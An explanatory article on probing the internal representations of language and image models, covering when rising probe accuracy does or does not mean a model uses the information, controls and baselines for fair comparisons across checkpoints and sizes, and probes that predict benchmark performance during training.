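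Adding a loss term that resembles the probe's task does not always prevent a decline. DINOv3's original loss already had a patch-level part, but the image-level part came to dominate. Dai and colleagues saw declines even with methods designed to train patch vectors. A mismatch between the training loss and the probe's task also doesn't explain why SLIP's linear-probe accuracy fell at only one of three model sizes, when zero-shot accuracy on the same ImageNet classes improved.

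Fine-tuning can help show how serious a decline is. The networks that gave worse probes did about as well as the others, or better, on most tasks after fine-tuning, both with Kornblith and colleagues' losses and with SLIP. A developer who plans to fine-tune could therefore ignore the fall in probe accuracy in these cases, although fine-tuning may have retaught the networks some of the missing information. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the decline in dense tasks persisted even when the encoder was fine-tuned, so an earlier checkpoint was the better starting point either way.

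## Does a more accurate probe mean the model uses the information?

No, probe accuracy shows only that some information can be read from a representation. The model's later layers may not use that information, or may turn it into the wrong answer, so probe accuracy can rise much more than the accuracy of the model's answers.

### Probing for facts given in the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured both kinds of accuracy on a task that needs no stored knowledge. Each prompt lists several pairs, such as "river: paint" and "lamp: count", followed by distracting tokens and a query such as "The task for lamp is:". The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model can only answer reliably by finding the right pair in the text. A probe predicted the task, out of 25 possible ones, from the representation at the query's last token. With six pairs in the prompt, the baseline is 16.7%, the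 accuracy of picking one of the listed tasks at random.

| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| 410 million | 10 | 0.47 (not significant) |
| 1 billion | 14 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 1.00 |
| 6.9 billion | 7 | 0.96 |

Probes on the two smallest models ended at or barely above the baseline. Probes on the three larger models ended between 65% and 71%, so a nearly sevenfold increase in size among these three made little difference. Safety probes, by contrast, improved steadily with model size.

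Probe accuracy also rose on the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters. It showed no trend on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the six checkpoints for that model covered only the first 34 billion training tokens. The OLMo-2 results are weaker evidence because the released files don't include the code for these probes, so other researchers can't check how the layer was chosen.

In a separate implementation of the test on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. At the last checkpoint, the probe was right on 95% of the prompts the model got wrong. Probe accuracy showed no sign of rising before the model's answers improved, but it was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is hard to tell when the rise began.

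A probe could beat the baseline by detecting which task came last in the list. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested this by keeping the list the same and changing only the query. Across 16 models, the rate at which the probe's answer followed the query was on average 37 percentage points above a 12.5% baseline. The probe was therefore detecting which task belonged to the item in the query.

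### Where an answer can get lost

For a language model's last step, let Z be the correct answer, R the final representation, S the scores for the possible answers and Ẑ the model's choice. Then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

H(Z | R) measures how uncertain an ideal reader who sees R would still be about the correct answer, and the other two terms work the same way. Each step from R to S to Ẑ can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If a probe on R is right when the model is wrong, the information could have been lost at either step.

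Ravulapalli and Chadha show by counterexample that such a probe need not have found anything missing from the scores. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R = Z, and S = (0, Z − 2).

| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice | Probe on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe is right on every example the model gets wrong, but the answer can also be read from the second score, which is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The remaining uncertainty about the answer is 0 bits given either R or S, and 1 bit given the model's choice. Adding 1.5 to the score for answer 1 would correct every error.

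Something close to this happens in a real model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the smallest Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

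| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| YES score minus NO score, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The probe's advantage over the scores almost disappears in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model gives worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter one, mainly because 113 of its answers contain neither YES nor NO. The probe is equally accurate on both models, so its accuracy doesn't reflect this problem.

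Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information was lost between R and S in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They trained one probe on the final representation and another on the scores of the 25 candidate answers, then compared them on prompts that the model got wrong. At the last checkpoint, the two probes had almost the same log loss, so there was no sign that the scores had lost information. But the test was weak because the probes had only 20 training examples per answer, the test prompts used new wording, and the probes' accuracies were 14% and 18%, close to the baseline.

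At step 1,000, the probe on the scores had a much lower log loss than the probe on the representation. The scores can't contain more information than the representation they are computed from, so this difference must come from how well each probe was fitted.

These comparisons cover only the model's last step. The accuracy gap between probes on the best layer and the final layer grew to 32 points during training. Some of the information a probe finds in the middle layers may therefore never reach the final layer in a form a linear probe can read.

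### Do models know more than they say?

Some researchers argue that models know things their answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and counts how often the correct answer scores higher. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations does better on this test than every score based on its output probabilities.

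One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
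| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe ranked answers better than the best output score did, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical gain was smaller, as using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

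Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar gap when they used probes to detect errors. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on outputs. Probes rarely beat the output-based scores on tasks they weren't trained on.

Both studies compared probes trained on labelled examples with output scores that used none. The inequality concerns the best possible use of the outputs, so part of the gap may come from the probes' training. The threshold problem in Villuri and colleagues' experiment can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, though, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change their ranking.

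Other evidence suggests that the gap is often small or absent. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in 12 models. On three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, this direction was less accurate than the best output score in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the direction was more accurate in 11 of the 12 models but had no advantage in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These benchmarks supply the possible answers, so the results don't rule out hidden knowledge when a model has to recall an obscure name by itself.

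A probe can also succeed by detecting an answer's visible features, such as its length and format. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions themselves, a classifier that used ten such features matched or beat the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activations to information from the outputs still raised AUROC in all four comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.060.

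### Better probes without new information

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that a comparison with the outputs can show a gain where none exists, even when the comparison seems fair.

First, the probe may be too simple to use the output fully. Suppose a model's output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is right with probability σ(O²), which is 73% at −1 and 1 and 50% at 0. A linear probe on O can't represent this symmetric pattern, so its best prediction is 65% every time. Adding O² as a second input improves the probe, even though O² adds no information beyond O.

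Liang and colleagues found the second way in an audit of six image models. They tested whether signals about how information moves through a network help a probe predict the network's errors. They replaced the labels with random ones that depended only on the model's confidence, so the signals could not add any information. A nonlinear probe still appeared to gain from the signals in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe never did.

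The false gains came from how the software chose when to stop training the probes. It kept the version with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared probes by log loss. The probe that used only confidence stopped training too early, which made the probe with internal signals look better. In a set of 120 tests, choosing the version by log loss instead reduced the false gains from 50 to 0. With a second implementation of the probe, even random noise in place of the internal signals had produced false gains in 80 of 120 tests.

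The corrected comparison was not very sensitive. When the researchers added a small real signal, the comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. So its failure to find an advantage for internal activations is weak evidence that none exists. The same applies to the comparison on Pythia.

### Testing use by changing the representation

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by changing the representation and seeing how the answers change. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this by steering: when the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's answer, then ran the remaining layers. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, this repaired 1.9% of the failures early in training and 66.8% at the end.

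Steering can also make correct answers wrong. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the last checkpoint it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

The growing success of steering could mean that the probe chose better targets or that the later layers responded more strongly. At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 failures, while steering towards the probe's answer repaired 56. The later layers could therefore already respond at that step, and the gap between the two results comes from cases where the probe was wrong. The saved results don't show how much each cause contributed over the whole run, and the researchers used different layers at different checkpoints. Successful steering also shows only that the later layers can respond to a direction, not that the unmodified model uses it.

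Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's representations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

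| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deletion on word prediction. Six is a small sample, and the result for dependencies is hard to interpret because removing that information required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions.

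In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and the researchers deleted the information only from its last layer. When they hid the words and deleted phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's predictions got worse. BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. For parts of speech, deletion hurt predictions most at a different layer from the one where a probe was most accurate.

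The test depends on deleting the right information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, a problem that two newer deletion methods avoided. Deleting too little can also mislead. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes a representation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first entry, deleting that entry disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. Jiang found that a refitted probe recovered nearly all its accuracy after one direction was deleted. The size of a deletion's effect on the model's answers therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the information.

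A probe and the model may also rely on mostly different features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the representations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into separate features. The features most important to a truth probe overlapped by about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% when removing features that mattered only to the probe.

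### Probes and answers after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, first on example answers and then with rewards or preferences. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on the same pairing task through these stages. Training on example answers reduced failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, while the accuracy of refitted probes rose from 79% to 95%. The later stages changed both very little.

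Probe accuracy did not track the model's accuracy when developers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 with rewards for writing code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend.

In another comparison during training with coding rewards, a fixed probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while refitted probes fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. Refitting therefore removed about half of the drop. The rest could be because the model lost information or because it encoded the information in a form that linear probes detect less well.

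### How to read a rising probe curve

Whether unused information matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A safety monitor only has to detect information, so a more accurate probe is useful even if the model never acts on that information. A developer who wants to know whether the model's answers are improving needs to plot the accuracy of those answers on the same examples, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, probe accuracy of 97% correctly showed that the model had improved at the task but overstated how well the model could do it.

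If probe accuracy rises while answers stay poor, the next step is to train a comparable probe on the output scores. If it does as well as the probe on the representation, the model may only need a different cut-off or a better prompt. For the smallest Qwen3 model, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, about as much as moving the cut-off did. If only the probe on the representation improves, the information may become useful after more training, but a probe curve alone can't show that it will.

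## What besides the representation can change a probe's accuracy?

Probe accuracy also depends on the length of the representation, the number of labels, the words in the test set, the layer probed and the settings of the training run. These can raise accuracy when the representation has not improved, or hide an improvement.

### Longer representations

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how much freedom a probe gains from the longer representations of larger models. Take N points in d dimensions, with no special alignment such as three points on one line. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points "yes" or "no", and the number that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

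C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k = 0 to d.

For the four corners of a square, N = 4 and d = 2, so a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

With 2,000 labelled examples and representations of 512 entries, a linear probe can fit fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁹ of the possible labellings. With 999 entries it can fit exactly half. With 4,096 it can fit all of them, so a probe on the widest model can be 100% accurate on its training examples even if the labels are random.

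This freedom does not by itself raise accuracy on held-out examples. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, so the expected test accuracy is 50% at any width. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a flexible probe predicted which answer the model DeepSeek-R1 would give to four-option exam questions. It was 88.0% accurate with the real labels and 28.2% accurate with random ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both figures are for the best layer, which may explain why the random-label accuracy is slightly above chance.

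Width can still raise or lower held-out accuracy in other ways. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out the theory for a simplified case. They compress the representation to its m strongest directions, then fit a linear regression to n labelled examples with no penalty on large weights. Part of the error on new examples comes from noise, which includes anything the retained directions can't predict. The regression multiplies that noise by

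min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|.

With 2,000 labels, this factor is 0.34 for 512 directions, 19 for 1,900 and 0.95 for 4,096. Noise lowers accuracy most when the number of directions is close to the number of labels. Accuracy could therefore dip in the middle of a series of model sizes just because one model's width happens to match the number of labels. A penalty on large weights reduces this effect.

The best number of directions to keep also changes during training. When Njaradi and colleagues probed Pythia checkpoints for sentiment with 2,000 labels, the best number was lower for later checkpoints. With much larger datasets, keeping more directions always helped, and with only about 100 labels, the best number was high again. When labels are fairly scarce, a probe that reads the whole representation can therefore understate how much a later checkpoint has improved.

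One control is to compress every model's representation to the same length, as Liu and colleagues did with random weighted sums. This discards more from the wider models. If the larger model still has the more accurate probe, width is unlikely to be the reason, but if its advantage disappears, the compression may have removed useful information. Another control is to use validation data to choose the number of directions separately for each model.

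### Probes that memorize words

Extra weights do more harm when the same words appear in the training and test sets, because the probe can memorize a label for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

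The table shows their results for ELMo. Unless it says otherwise, the probe reads the first layer above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

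The large neural network is as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it could reach nearly the same accuracy by memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Using fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights could also help. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can mislead because accuracy on the control task also depends on how clearly the representation identifies each word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, which made it the least selective probe by this measure, although another test had found the opposite. If training blurs the identity of words, selectivity will rise even when information about grammar stays the same. ELMo's two layers may be an example, since probe accuracy is lower on the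 second layer than on the first by 0.6 points for the real task and 6 points for the control task. Researchers who compare checkpoints should report both accuracies as well as the difference.

A control task should target whatever shortcut the data allows, which may not be word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

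### Untrained networks and word counts

Even a network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained nonlinear probes on an untrained network and several trained ones. When the probes were trained on all the labelled sentences, accuracy for parts of speech was only 3 percentage points lower with the untrained network than with the best of the trained networks. The gap was 8 points for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe a word's grammatical role in detail.

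With 1% of the labels, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse than giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that with plenty of labels, the probe had memorized combinations of neighbouring words. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained network gave the best results.

A large training set for the probe can raise its accuracy at early checkpoints and make later progress look small. Using very few labels causes the opposite problem, because every probe is then close to chance under Wu and Wei's label law. Plotting accuracy across checkpoints for several numbers of labels guards against both problems.

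One untrained network may be unusually good or bad, so a fair test uses many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, uses 100. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the probe on the trained model beats the probes on all 100 random networks, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of those probes match it, p is 5/101, or about 0.05.

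On this test, sentiment probes on BERT beat guessing at every layer but did not significantly beat probes on random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes significantly beat those on random networks only at the middle layers. The sentiment result may reflect the probes more than BERT. Each probe had 900 training sentences for 768 inputs, close to the ratio at which noise does the most damage in Njaradi and colleagues' theory, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

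A random baseline's accuracy also depends on which parts of the model are randomized. To probe for the locations of places, the researchers kept the token embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Comparing a trained model with a fully random one would credit the trained model's later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

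Within a training run, the step-0 checkpoint can serve as the untrained baseline. Comparing model sizes requires a separate untrained baseline for each size, because probes can also be more accurate on larger random networks, as Li and colleagues found for proteins.

Another baseline is a classifier that uses only word counts. For context-dependent moral meaning, Reblitz-Richardson required probes to beat such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points. The classifier's score doesn't depend on the language model, so it can't create a trend across checkpoints or model sizes, but a high score can hide one, as in the public safety datasets.

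### Choosing a layer

The last layer of a language model is rarely the best one to probe, though researchers often use it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. The best layer was usually near the middle and beat the last one by 2% to 16%. Layers also change at different rates during training. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first layers settled early, while the middle ones changed the most. The curve of probe accuracy over training may therefore look quite different from one layer to another.

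The best layer to probe in an image model may depend on the dataset, which could explain why two studies seem to conflict. Skean and colleagues tested only ImageNet and found that accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of five models. The exception was AIM, which predicts the next patch. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of model on 18 datasets and found that earlier layers were often better. Earlier layers helped most on the datasets least like the pretraining images, such as quick drawings.

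Odonnat and colleagues also probed nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points average accuracy rises from the smallest model in each family to the largest. The normalized version comes from inside the layer, after a step that rescales the vector.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Last layer | 60% of the way through | 60%, normalized | Best location for each model |
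|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7–8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1–8 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1–12 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

For Llama 3, the benefit of size ranges from 3.3 to 5.8 points across the columns, even though the models and tasks are the same in each. The location within a layer can also change the width of the vector that the probe reads. In image models, the most accurate probes usually read the middle of the layer's feedforward part, where the vector is generally wider than the layer's output. Some of their advantage may come from that extra width.

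Picking the best layer by its test score creates a further bias, which grows with the number of layers. Suppose every layer's probe has a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 500 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score about 82.9% on average, and the best of 48 would score about 84.0%. The deeper model would appear 1.1 points better only because it has more layers to choose from. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller.

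Choosing the layer on validation data removes the bias. Using a fixed relative depth also works and takes less computation. In the language models Odonnat and colleagues studied, the normalized vector 60% of the way through the model captured 86% of the gain from choosing the best location on test data. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose 60% after seeing the same results.

Probing the same layer throughout a training run can put earlier checkpoints at a disadvantage if the layer was chosen to suit the finished model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) probed layer 24 at seven pretraining checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The probe had to identify which of nine sentences the researchers had altered inside the model. They used the method of alteration that gave the released model its most accurate answers, which could also favor later checkpoints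 over earlier ones. Their data split is a good one to copy because it kept all trials based on the same passage in the same part, so the probe could not gain from recognizing a passage.

### Fixed probes on a changing model

Fixed probes can also lose accuracy when developers fine-tune a finished model. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found this with two chatbots. They trained the models on invented documents to give them new beliefs and behaviours. In one version, they trained the chatbot directly. In the other, called grafting, they trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the chatbot.

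They fitted truth probes to each original chatbot and applied them unchanged to the new versions, to see if the probes still separated real things from fictional ones. They also measured the model's own belief gap, which is the average probability it gives to "real" for things that exist minus the average for well-known fictional ones such as Harry Potter.

| Model | Version | AUROC of fixed probe | Belief gap (points) |
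|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Original | 0.84 | 85 |
| | Grafted | 0.75 | 63 |
| | Trained directly | 0.65 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Original | 0.84 | 87 |
| | Grafted | 0.83 | 81 |
| | Trained directly | 0.82 | 50 |

On Qwen3, the probe and the model's beliefs got worse together. On Llama 3.3, direct training cut the belief gap by two-fifths, but the probe's AUROC hardly changed. However, the average difference between the probe's scores for real and made-up things fell from 29 to 11 points. A monitor with a fixed cut-off could fail after such a change, even though the probe's ranking, which AUROC measures, is nearly as good as before.

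Refitting the probe on each version would show how much of the drop on Qwen3 came from information moving to other directions. Fixed probes remain useful for testing whether an existing monitor will still work after an update.

### Two rising curves always correlate

Suppose probe accuracy and a benchmark score both rise at each of seven checkpoints. Their rank correlation is then 1. Seven values can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways, and only two of those orders give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so the p-value is 2/5,040, or about 0.0004.

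That p-value assumes every order was equally likely, which is not true of measurements from a single training run. It is good evidence that probe accuracy rises with training, but no evidence of a link with the benchmark, because anything else that rose throughout training, such as the total electricity used, would have the same correlation with probe accuracy and the same p-value. The same limitation applies to Ravulapalli and Chadha's correlation of 1.00, from seven checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia.

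The problem also affects comparisons between models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the curves of probe scores for different sizes of PolyPythia model had an average correlation of 0.99, and concluded that small models are a good guide to how large ones develop. But the correlation would be high even if the curves differed in their finer details, because they all rise early and then flatten, and the calculation pooled easy and hard tasks.

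One remedy is to correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the scores themselves. In this example with invented numbers, both scores rise throughout:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 60 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 86 |
| Benchmark score | 30 | 33 | 40 | 42 | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Change in probe accuracy | – | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
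| Change in benchmark score | – | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The scores have a rank correlation of 1, but their changes between checkpoints have an ordinary correlation of −0.04, so knowing that the probe improved a lot would not help predict how much the benchmark improved. Taking differences amplifies noise, though, and the changes can still correlate if both measures improve quickly at first and slowly later.

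Comparing several training runs at the same step avoids the shared trend, because all the runs have had the same amount of training. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If the runs with better probes also have lower loss, training time can't be the reason. With ten runs, the correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a weak link would be hard to detect. Researchers can also compare models at matched loss, as Liu and colleagues did.

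### Seeds and learning rates

A single training run can also be unrepresentative. Most PolyPythias runs of the same size developed similarly, but two of the ten with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low benchmark scores. A researcher with only one of those runs could mistake an accident of training for an effect of model size. Such outliers are also useful because they let researchers compare models that differ in quality at the same size and training step. The published probe curves average over seeds, so it would be worth comparing individual seeds next.

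MultiBERTs is a set of 25 fully trained BERT models that differ in their random seeds. Only five of them have intermediate checkpoints, so the set is better suited to measuring variation between seeds at the end of training than during it.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, changes during most training runs. In the Pythia models, it rises briefly and then declines until the end. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between probes fitted to successive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means the probes use the same directions. The angle peaked at around step 2,000, when the learning rate was near its highest, and fell to about 20° by the end of training.

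Representations may therefore settle late in a run partly because the learning rate has fallen and the steps are smaller, so a probe curve that flattens late doesn't necessarily mean that the model has nothing left to learn. The small steps at the end of training also probably favour a finished model over a midway checkpoint. Researchers can keep the learning rate constant after the warm-up, as Liu and colleagues did, or briefly train each checkpoint with a declining learning rate before probing it.

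### A protocol for comparing checkpoints or sizes

Apart from the extra training runs in steps 7 and 8, these steps cost little more than training additional probes.

1. Decide in advance which property to probe and which measure of model quality to compare it with.
2. Use the same test examples for every model, and keep repeated words, passages and templates out of the test set if they appear in the training set.
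3. Use one type of probe, refit it on every model, and put the activations on a common scale. Choose the penalty on large weights with validation data.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least three numbers of labels.
5. Choose the layer on validation data or use a fixed relative depth, and publish the results for all layers.
6. Report the scores of a control task, a word-count classifier and an untrained network of each size next to the probe's accuracy. When comparing sizes, also compress the representations to a common length.
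7. Compare checkpoints at the same stage of the learning-rate schedule, and use several seeds where possible.
8. Test the link with quality by correlating changes, comparing seeds at the same step, or comparing models at matched loss.

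## Can probes replace benchmark runs during training?

Probes can replace some benchmark runs, mainly those that check a training run for large changes. They aren't yet accurate enough to choose between checkpoints with similar scores.

Developers want a substitute for benchmark runs because many current benchmarks are slow. On a generative benchmark, the model must write a full solution to every question, often several times, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per attempt. Measuring loss takes far less compute, but developers can't identify the best checkpoint from loss alone, because models with the same loss can differ in quality.

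### Predicting whether the model will succeed

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* tests probes that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The probes use the model's representations of the question, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

Most probes predict a property of the input that stays the same at every checkpoint, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe can also predict whether the model can solve an equation, which may change from one checkpoint to the next. Developers would track the average prediction of this second kind of probe because it estimates the benchmark score, and would use the probe's accuracy only to judge how far to trust that estimate.

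The method has three steps:

1. At one checkpoint, the model answers each training question several times (eight during pretraining). The share of correct answers is the question's label.
2. The researchers train the probe to predict that share.
3. At later checkpoints, they run new questions through the model once and apply the same probe.

The best probe was a small transformer that runs alongside the model. At layer k it computes

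Z_k = Decoder_k(Z_(k−1) + W_k · H_k).

H_k holds the model's representations at that layer, W_k reduces them to the probe's width, and Z_k holds the probe's own representations. This design makes the probe much more flexible than a linear one.

The researchers compared it with three alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 after 800,000 steps. They used six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, and counted a question as solved if at least half of the model's answers to it were correct.

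| Predictor | Average AUROC | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit from the loss on each question | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Small trained changes to the model's own weights | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Small transformer | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The first two baselines are weak. The linear probe averages the predictions of separate regressions at every layer, including layers that may carry little useful information. The loss fit compares questions at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't test how well held-out loss ranks checkpoints.

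A small transformer trained at step 200,000 was almost as accurate on the final OLMo-3 checkpoint. In a similar test on Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, its AUROC on the final checkpoint was 0.74.

New probes trained on two versions of OLMo-3 produced after pretraining had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 for the version that follows instructions and 0.78 to 0.81 for the one that reasons at length. The reasoning version's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.68 on graduate-level science questions. These results don't show whether a probe trained during pretraining would still work on either version.

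### A good ranking with the wrong average

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions at one checkpoint. A probe could rank them well by detecting only how hard each question is, and not whether the model has changed. To test for this, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
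| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.79 |
| With some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.78 |
| With twice as much noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.76 |

The larger amount of noise lowered the actual score by 20.5 points but the predicted score by only 6.0, and AUROC hardly changed. The probe's average moved in the right direction, so it could serve as a warning, but it greatly underestimated the drop.

Ordinary training also made the predictions less accurate. On Apertus, the squared error of a probe trained at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 at that checkpoint to 0.138 at the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using the older probe.

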